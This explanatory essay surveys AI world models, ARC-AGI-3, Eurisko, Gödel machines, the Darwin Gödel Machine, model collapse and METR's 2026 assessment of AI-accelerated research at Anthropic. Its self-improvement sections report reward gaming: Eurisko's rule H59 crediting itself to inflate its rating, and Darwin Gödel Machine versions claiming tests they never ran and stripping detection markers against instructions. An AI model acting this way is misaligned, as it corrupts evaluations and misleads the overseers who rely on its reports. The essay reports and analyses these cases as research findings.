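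They then tested for the force itself. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of the Sun's eight planets, and its predictions for the other 99% were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression to its answers. This is a search through many possible formulas for a short one that fits. Five samples of its answers produced five different laws, and one of them was

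F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

This formula doesn't include distance, and its largest possible value is less than twice its smallest. In the simulations, planets orbited at 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. By Newton's law, the star pulls a planet almost 20,000 times as hard at the near end of this range as at the far end. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure on the oracle's answers, they got Newton's law all five times.

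The comparison with the oracle is a little unfair, because the oracle was given each planet's mass and the network can't work it out from positions alone. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning. The network also failed the test on the Sun's planets, where the objection doesn't apply because they scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the mass.

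They also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. All three could have recited Newton's law, so a model can evidently have read a law without recognising where it applies. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

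The Othello results suggest that the networks instead learned enough about the board to predict moves, which is what training had rewarded. A transformer trained on Othello games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned similar networks to draw the board, the networks often drew a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves. What they learned was still useful. After further training, the transformer correctly identified which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had never been trained on games.

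### Why the network missed gravitation

Part of the failure seems to come from how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis of the map into 7,000 strips, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave the network each position as strip numbers. A transformer treats such numbers as arbitrary labels, so at first it has no indication that strip 3,500 is next to strip 3,501.

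*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the trained network and found that it had learned the order of the strips only roughly. A circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds in the network's map. Newton's law depends on distance, which nobody could calculate accurately from such a map.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates. At first, small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random errors to the positions during training, which taught the networks to recover. They then varied how many past positions each network received.

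Newton's laws need only two. If x is the planet's present coordinate, x₋ the previous one, M the star's mass and Δt the time between them, the next coordinate is approximately

2x − x₋ − (GMx/r³) × Δt²

and the same goes for y. Suppose GM = 1, Δt = 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity reduces x by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, so it arrives at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

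Liu and colleagues searched the networks' internal numbers for the force and the measurements of the ellipse. They scored each quantity by R², which is 1 if a weighted sum of the internal numbers gives the quantity exactly and 0 if the sum does no better than always guessing the average.

| Positions received | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

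The network given two past positions calculated something very close to Newton's force, while the one given 100 mainly fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. Networks with longer histories also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Training a network only to predict orbits may therefore lead it away from the deeper law.

Two positions were enough partly because every orbit in this experiment had the same star. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' simulations had different masses, and two positions give a planet's speed but not how strongly the star bends its path. The result explains a good deal about the original failure, but it doesn't show that the same change would have fixed it.

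A stronger test is whether a network uses the quantity that researchers find in it. IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, describes such a test on a transformer that predicted the motion of a weight on a spring. Researchers found a standard formula for this motion represented inside the network. When they altered that representation, the predictions changed as the formula implied.

Liu argued in a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, that a network that has learned Kepler's ellipses still has a world model. People can predict where a ball will land without knowing any equations, and several models may fit the same facts equally well. He is right that the ellipse is a model and not just a memory of past orbits, but it is much narrower than Newton's laws. Liu noted that it fails for chaotic motion, and suggested training networks on more varied tasks so that ellipses would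 no longer be enough.

### Networks that found a law

A network had already led researchers to Newton's law of gravity. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of data on the real Sun, planets and larger moons, 31 bodies in all. For every pair of bodies, a network calculated the force between them from their separation and one adjustable number per body. The program added up the forces on each body and divided by that body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusted the network and the 31 numbers until the accelerations matched the data.

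Symbolic regression on the pushes and pulls then gave Newton's formula, and the adjustable numbers turned out to be the masses. The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. However, the researchers had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, which say that acceleration is force divided by mass and that two bodies push or pull each other equally. The machine found how gravity weakens with distance, but people had supplied the idea that forces act between the bodies.

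*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) concludes that models without built-in structure can't infer the true dynamics from trajectories alone, but that a small amount of structure, such as a separate term for energy lost to friction, makes a large difference.

An experiment with pendulums suggests that this is too pessimistic. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six video-generating systems on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded the systems only for reproducing the clips. Before this training, none of them could make the lamp swing normally.

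The period of a real pendulum depends slightly on how far it swings:

T = T₀ × (1 + θ²/16 + …)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle, in radians. A pendulum that takes 2 seconds for a tiny swing takes about 2.15 seconds when it swings out to 60°. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the lamp's squared movement in training, so a system could have ignored it at little cost. Li and colleagues then had the systems show a lamp released at various angles with no earthquake. Given two seconds of earlier motion, five of the six lengthened the period of large swings, and came closer to the true period than to a constant one.

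Most of the systems failed when given only one picture of the lamp at 60°. In one system's video the lamp hung motionless in the air, although the same system had swung it correctly when given two seconds of motion. The system had learned how a pendulum moves but couldn't work out from one picture how this one was moving. So a network that fails a test for a law may have learned the law but be unable to work out the object's current state. The orbit network's poor map of positions could likewise have hidden some of what it had learned, although the five contradictory force laws make it unlikely that it had learned Newton's.

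### ARC-AGI-3

Unlike the orbit network, which could only observe, a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to act, without being told the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, released the test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player receives a picture of the grid, and nothing changes until the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell.

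Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. In one game, a maze with guards, later levels add moving patrols. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, inside and outside, and gravity. They also ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure nobody could pass any level after the first by luck.

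The score depends on how many actions a player needs on each level compared with people. A player that needs 200 actions where people need 40 gets less credit, even if it finishes. This penalises blind trial and error, but a machine can compute for any length of time between actions without lowering its score. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. People could solve every game, though one person could not necessarily solve them all.

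When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI system scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness and 99.9% on another. A harness is the software through which a model receives information and acts. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are for games that the foundation does not publish.

### Two harnesses

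A long game produces more text than a model can easily handle at once, so the harness limits what Astra keeps from earlier turns. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and software condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The difference between the two harnesses was largest when Astra did little reasoning on each turn.

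| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

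The headline goes too far, however, because the model made a large difference as well as the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect on Sol of retaining reasoning and condensing conversations. If Sol's 7.8% had also tripled, it would have been about 23%, still far below Astra's score. On the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol.

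The standard harness is better for comparing models, because it treats them all alike. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a machine with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even in games they could finish, and acknowledged that it was wrong about Astra.

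Astra's notes provide some evidence of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which an entry such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for moving coloured mechanisms in order. In a separate trial where it could write and run programs, it wrote one to find its way through the maze, then others for combat, for predicting the patrols and for comparing its predictions with what happened. So Astra built and corrected its own model of the game as it played, although people had set up the training that enabled this.

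This is better evidence of having found the rules than accurate forecasts of orbits. A player that only continued familiar patterns would struggle in a game designed to be new, and would waste actions. But a player can win without finding all the rules, much as the Othello networks predicted legal moves without tracking the whole board. Training on similar games may also have helped the player win. The foundation thinks such training helped with its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning without being told it. The foundation made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games different from the public ones, which makes that kind of shortcut harder.

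The games also have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. ARC Prize says Astra's result doesn't prove it has general intelligence, and that the test lacks the complexity of the real world. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) describes a test somewhat closer to science, in which a language model has a limited number of experiments to discover the hidden law of a simulated world. The model must then explain the law in words and write a program that applies it, so people can check the law as well as the forecasts. The model chooses its own experiments in some trials but not in others, so comparing them shows how much good choices help.

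### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, because they lack an adequate world model. In a 2022 paper he argued that an intelligent machine must be able to predict the results of its possible actions and use those predictions to plan. Children learn how objects move and fall mostly by watching and handling them, and he thinks text contains too little of this knowledge.

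He has also argued that a model that writes one word at a time will go wrong in long answers. If each word has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and nothing can bring it back, the chance that an answer of n words stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, about 37% of 100-word answers would stay on course.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that mistakes can't be corrected. Astra wrote a program to compare its predictions with events, so it could notice and correct mistakes. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't predict the results of actions, since the games require such predictions. LeCun could reasonably reply that a grid of coloured cells that changes only when the player acts is about the easiest world to model. The orbit experiment gives him some support, because the network predicted orbits accurately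 without learning Newton's law. But the experiment tested a small network trained only on orbits, which is a poor guide to what a large language model can do.

LeCun's alternative is a design called JEPA, which learns to predict a summary of what it will observe next instead of every detail. To predict traffic, for example, a system doesn't need to predict how every leaf beside the road will move. This approach is sensible, but the lamp experiment shows that systems that generate every pixel can also learn a subtle physical law. However, most of the experiment's clips had a plain black background, so there were few irrelevant details to predict.

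The alternative has also had difficulties. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three systems that, like MuZero, predict how an action will change their internal state. One of them, LeWM, is a JEPA. The tasks were very simple, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. A system passed if its predicted internal state for a later moment matched the one it produced from the real picture at that moment.

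None of the three systems modelled the tasks faithfully. When they learned from pictures, their predictions for the pole went wrong within 0.6 seconds. They could usually estimate where objects were but were worse at estimating their speed, which a single picture of the lamp also leaves out. The two systems that weren't JEPAs could still get high scores on the tasks, so a system can succeed at a task even with a bad model. LeWM didn't do well because it planned with its predictions, which weren't good enough.

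These are small systems, so the result doesn't refute LeCun's proposal. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that a JEPA can recover the true state of its world under certain conditions. The JEPA would still have to learn how actions change that state. The training data also have to cover the possible states evenly. In a test with a simulated arm, the method recovered the state when the arm moved at random, but not when the arm pursued a goal, because it then spent most of its time in a few positions.

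## Programs that rewrite their own methods

The game programs and weather networks learned by procedures that people had written and that the programs could not change. Around 1980 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built Eurisko, a program that could also change its own procedures.

Eurisko grew out of Douglas Lenat's earlier program AM, the Automated Mathematician. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for examples of any new concept. By changing and combining its concepts, AM arrived at numbers, then arithmetic, then the primes. But after about 200 discoveries, it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

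Lenat thought the trouble was that he had written AM's heuristics for sets, and they did not suit numbers. The program needed new heuristics, and he wanted it to discover them the same way it discovered concepts.

### Rules stored as data

Eurisko kept each concept in a unit, a record with labelled slots. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had slots for its categories, a pointer to its firing table, and a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000. Heuristics, the program's rules, were units too, as Lenat explains in *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts*. Their slots held the conditions under which they applied and the actions to take. Because heuristics acted on units, they could act on other heuristics.

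For example, one rule was that any operation that has often succeeded is worth generalising. Rules counted as operations, so Eurisko applied this one to a successful rule called H12, replacing "and" with "or" in H12's quick test for whether it might be relevant. The new version passed the test much more often but was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one never to replace "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions. Eurisko followed the new rules only some of the time, recorded how each one did, and eventually made the rule about "and" and "or" permanent.

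Eurisko therefore changed part of its own method of improvement, which is the kind of feedback that Good's argument requires.

### The Traveller tournaments

In a tournament of the war game Traveller, each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. A ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, so there were about 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Lenat described the game to Eurisko in 146 units and gave it a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun.

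Eurisko made random changes to the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and compared the winner with the loser. It then proposed several rules that would have favoured the winner, and tested them by checking past battles or designing more fleets. It soon found that more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour all helped. One of its most general rules was to choose a nearly, but not quite, extreme design.

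Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about 15 ships and sank five, but its opponent had only 20. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46.

Eurisko's fleet also included a ship so small and agile that ordinary weapons could not hit it. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat outlasted the rest of a losing fleet in a simulation. Under the rules, the other ships could withdraw behind this one for repairs and then restart the battle. Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, who surrendered.

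The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. According to Johnson, they then told Lenat that they would end the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he did not enter again.

The people Eurisko beat were experienced players, and the game's designers had calculated that the best fleet would be about 20 giant ships. But Lenat admitted that Eurisko had mostly discovered loopholes. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Eurisko had modelled the rules better than its opponents had, but it learned almost nothing about real ships.

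Lenat read the results about every 12 hours of running time, removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and Eurisko and wrote that neither could have won alone. A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suspects that even 40% is too much for Eurisko, since Lenat was promoting his software, and thinks the program was just a tool for tedious calculations. The kind of help Lenat gave matters more than the exact percentages. A simulated battle could identify the better fleet, but a bad rule might waste a lot of time before its effects became clear. Lenat noticed some of these rules early, so his judgement was part of Eurisko's feedback.

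### Why most of Eurisko's changes failed

One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the highest possible rating. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. When he watched it run, he found that it had earned this rating without discovering anything, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko gave a new conjecture a high Worth.

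This sort of trick was hard to prevent because the rules could rewrite any safeguard Lenat added, so he eventually protected a small part of the program from all changes. Another new rule was to eliminate every machine-written heuristic, but it happened to be among the first that Eurisko eliminated.

When Lenat first applied AM's heuristics to one another, nearly all the new heuristics were useless. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute this to how the programs represented knowledge. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. Its code for "set of sets", for example, checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. If AM changed "set" to "list" throughout, it got "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so small changes to short pieces of Lisp often produce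 meaningful mathematics.

Heuristics have no such relation to Lisp, and their code was much longer. A blind change to a page of code usually breaks it, so Lenat divided each heuristic into dozens of slots, each with a narrow purpose, such as specifying what to print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko's changes began to produce useful heuristics.

If this diagnosis is right, AM owed much of its success to the people who designed Lisp. The diagnosis also explains why AM stopped making discoveries. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, changing them became less and less likely to produce anything sensible. A self-improving program could have the same problem if each improvement makes its code longer and harder to change.

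The repair didn't lead to an explosion. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new rule about sets or numbers. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but no automated super-mathematicians had followed.

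### The Gödel machine

Eurisko also edited its own Lisp code. Lisp has a test called EQUAL, which checks whether two things have the same contents, and a faster one called EQ, which checks whether they are the same object in the computer's memory. Eurisko detected that the two often gave the same result and tried replacing EQUAL with EQ. This occasionally made the program faster, but most of the replacements introduced bugs, because EQ gives the wrong answer when two separate objects have the same contents. The replacement would have been safe wherever a proof showed that this could never happen.

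In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change itself only after proving that the change would serve its goal. The design in *Gödel Machines* starts with axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code and goal. Part of the code searches for such a proof. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of the code, including the search itself.

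The machine must prove more than that the new code is better than the old. By rewriting itself now, it may lose the chance to find something better, so it has to prove that

expected reward from rewriting now > expected reward from continuing to search

Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but another day of searching would raise it to 130. If the machine's axioms are true, it can't prove that rewriting now is better than searching further, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available to it, so it never gets stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

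This guarantee depends on the axioms, including the one that defines the goal. If the goal were a high Worth in Eurisko's sense, a Gödel machine could prove that H59 served that goal well.

The larger difficulty is finding a proof at all. A programmer can prove that one sorting routine gives the same results as another in fewer steps. It is harder to prove that a language model will write better software if it is given a new tool for running tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such a tool may help one model and confuse another, depending on how each was trained. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would need axioms about the billions of numbers in the model and about the tasks it will be given. Even if a proof existed, it might be enormously long, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

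Before handing control to a successor, a machine should verify that whatever the successor proves is true, since the successor will act on those proofs. If both rely on the same axioms, the machine can't prove this, because Gödel's theorem implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own soundness.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber argued that if no rewrite of a program can be proved useful, people won't find a useful one either. But people often find improvements by trying out changes, even though they may well be unable to prove that those changes are useful. Requiring a proof would rule out most of the changes that have improved AI so far.

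### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a language model together with code that lets it work as a programmer. The model never changes, but the code does. At first the code gave the model only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. The system then repeated four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
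2. Have the parent study the records of its attempts at programming tasks and propose a new feature for itself.
3. Have the parent write the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new version on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A version's chance of being chosen as a parent is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has. Suppose one version solves 50% of the tasks and has five working children, while another solves 40% and has one. Their weights are about 0.5/5 = 0.1 and 0.4/1 = 0.4, so the second is four times as likely to be chosen. Mediocre versions stay in the archive because one of their descendants may turn out to be the best.

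Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included better editing tools and ways of handling long tasks. The language model had probably seen some SWE-bench tasks in training, but the first and last versions used the same model, so that exposure can't easily explain the rise. Choosing the best of 80 versions overstates the improvement a little, but luck is unlikely to account for 30 percentage points.

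The system did worse when Zhang and colleagues had the original version make all the changes instead of letting improved versions make them. This is fairly direct evidence that the improved versions were better at making improvements, which Eurisko's tournament wins could not establish. The system also did worse without its archive, when each version had to build on the one before.

Better tools can improve a fixed language model's performance only up to a point. People also wrote the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the system couldn't change it. Zhang and colleagues assume that a system that programs better is also better at modifying itself. That is reasonable for writing a new feature, but less clearly true for deciding which feature would help.

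The system also gamed its score. Some versions reported the results of tests they had never run. The researchers asked the system to fix this, and scored the fixes with a program that looked for markers in the record of each attempt. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the researchers had told it not to. Lenat fixed H59 by protecting part of the program. That would stop a system from rewriting the scoring program, but here the score also depended on records the system could change.

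Later systems have removed some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well whole families of versions perform, so a version with a modest score can be a good parent if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Eurisko could edit its control procedure too, but Lenat reported that this had always led to bugs.

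### Training on a model's own output

A more thorough self-improving system would also train its own successor, and the easiest training data to obtain would be its own writing. In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. The models got worse, a decline the researchers called model collapse. Given the start of a passage about medieval buildings, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

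The mathematician Hector Zenil has used the same idea against the singularity. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start with perfect imitation. If Q is the old model's distribution of outputs and R is the new one's, the usual training score is

loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how varied the old model's outputs are, and the new model can't affect it. D measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are the same. So the best possible successor is an exact copy, and the process produces no improvement.

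Imitation also loses variety when each generation learns from a finite sample. If each generation simply copies the frequencies in N outputs of the one before, the chance that two random outputs differ falls on average by 1/N of its value each time. With N = 100, that chance halves after 69 generations. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and if it is absent, no later generation can recover it.

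This argument assumes that each generation learns only from the previous one's output, and that nothing selects the better outputs. If a share α of each new model comes from an accurate outside source, the model's distance from that source is multiplied by 1 − α each generation. When α is 10%, less than a tenth of the original error is left after 22 generations.

The share can even shrink towards zero. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the error is left after 99 generations. With 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the error always remains, because the shares add up to a finite total. Zenil and colleagues correct an earlier claim that the share must stay above some fixed minimum. They also cite work in which keeping the old data prevented the decline. Model collapse is therefore a danger of particular ways of training, and a model may safely learn from much machine-written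 text.

### What an outside check changes

Suppose a model solves a programming problem correctly in 30% of its attempts. If its successor learns to imitate all of these attempts, it will also be right 30% of the time. But suppose someone runs each attempt through a set of tests that 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones pass, and trains the successor only on those that pass. Then

new odds of being right = old odds × 0.9/0.3

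The odds triple with each generation, so the model goes from 30% to 56%, 79% and 92% without anyone giving it a solution. Imperfect tests are enough, as long as they pass correct programs more often than wrong ones. If they passed both equally often, as the grammar test at Lagado did with true and false statements, the percentage would stay the same. If a judge passed convincing mistakes more often than correct answers, the model would get worse with each generation.

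The check can't help if the model never solves the problem, since tripling odds of zero still gives zero. A program may also pass the tests and still be wrong.

Zenil and colleagues accept all this, and give self-play and proof checkers as examples of outside checks that don't need a person. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. The comparison suits a model that only imitates itself, but not one whose outputs have to pass independent tests.

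A related objection is that a closed system can't create information about the world. A theorem called the data-processing inequality proves this, but a system may not have used all the information it already has. Suppose a record states which of 1,024 boxes contains a coin, and a reader has time to check the entries for only half of them. The record contains 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,024), and the reader gets 5.5 of them on average. With more time the reader can get all 10 but never more. Similarly, a chess program can improve for a long time by working out more of what the rules already imply.

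Zenil and colleagues conclude that self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing them. They write in the paper's subtitle that the singularity is not near without it. Any system that does this meets their requirement, including a neural network, and they write that the developers of Fable and Astra already use such methods. Astra's programs for predicting the patrols in ARC-AGI-3 seem to be an example. The argument is sound for systems that learn only by imitating their own output, but it barely applies to the systems that companies are now building.

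Researchers tested 26 language models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits from simple programs. Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture of many hypotheses. If a mixture gives a tenth of its weight to a rule that just counts digits, it can never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind that rule in total. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the counting rule and the median was 36.5 bits behind. This is good evidence that these models don't predict as Solomonoff's method would. It doesn't show how well much larger models would do, or that a model needs this guarantee to improve with the help of an outside check.

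### Replacing human judgement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". In these terms, Eurisko's simulated battles were a partial substitute for Lenat's judgment, because he still had to read the results every morning. The survey ranks such signals by strength, from formal checkers such as Lean down to a model's assessment of its own work, and finds that systems with stronger signals have improved themselves more.

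There is evidence that the weakest signal, a model's own judgment, often fails. When researchers asked language models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, the models mostly couldn't, and sometimes made their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision improved fluency and style more than accuracy. Almost all the new systems of this kind in the survey therefore rely on an outside signal, such as the results of running code or searching for facts.

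The survey contains much less evidence about systems that change their own standard of success. In nearly all the papers, changes are evaluated automatically and people check the results. AI companies may have gone further, but Chen and colleagues could see only what the companies published.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that once a model approaches human ability in a subject, people's ratings may no longer contain enough information to improve it. The results of AlphaZero's games, for example, were a better guide than a grandmaster's opinion of its moves would have been. But in subjects with no such results, a system that has surpassed its human judges may have nothing better to learn from than their ratings.

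Someone or something also has to decide what to try. Chen and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because their ranking applies only after someone has chosen what to evaluate. *Rehearse* (2026) studies programs that repeatedly modify and retrain a model, and describes a "confidence cliff", in which a program's judgement of what to try next becomes more definite but less reliable as its successes accumulate. As a remedy, it proposes comparing each idea with the results of similar past attempts before doing a full training run. AM could have benefited from something similar, because a proof checker could have established that no number is both odd and even, but not whether the question was worth pursuing.

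## AI used to build AI at Anthropic in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the tools around a fixed language model. An AI company can also change the model itself, its training data and its training method, and by 2026 Anthropic's researchers were using Claude for much of this work. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. But writing code is only part of research, so we can't tell from Claude's share of the code how much sooner the next model will be ready.

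Anthropic invited METR to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic showed METR data on how it trained its models, how much computing power it used and how its unreleased models scored on tests. It also shared its own forecasts and let METR interview staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

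### Progress on the capability index

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined test score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year the company made about as much progress as in the previous two.

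METR's figure includes unreleased models. Three of them, which Anthropic called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR added new unreleased models.

The unreleased models also make it less likely that scores jumped only once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise rose at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue this, but thinks nobody can maintain it after seeing the unreleased ones. A single jump might come from one good idea or one unusually large training run, and it would be a poor guide to the following year.

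The ratio also depends on the old pace. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace in the invented example was 12 points a year, the new pace of 19 is only 1.6 times as fast.

The index may also miss some kinds of progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the company's August risk report, Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. If so, a company's models can become more useful for building AI while hardly improving on a general index.

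On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded from METR's tests that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure in public models (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. A year of work would bring about 16 months of progress at the old pace if the figure were 1.3, and three years if it were 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

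The human baseline here is Anthropic as an organisation before October 2025, when it had weaker AI tools. Beating that baseline shows that people working with Claude now improve AI faster than the company did then, but not that Claude is a better AI researcher than any of those people.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A company could also speed up progress by expanding its computing power more quickly. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing wasn't the cause. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, although it calls this very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This 80% is unrelated to Claude's share of the code. In the invented example, the pace rose from 10 points a year to 19. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, the pace would be about 12 points a year without AI, and AI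 alone would have raised it to about 17.

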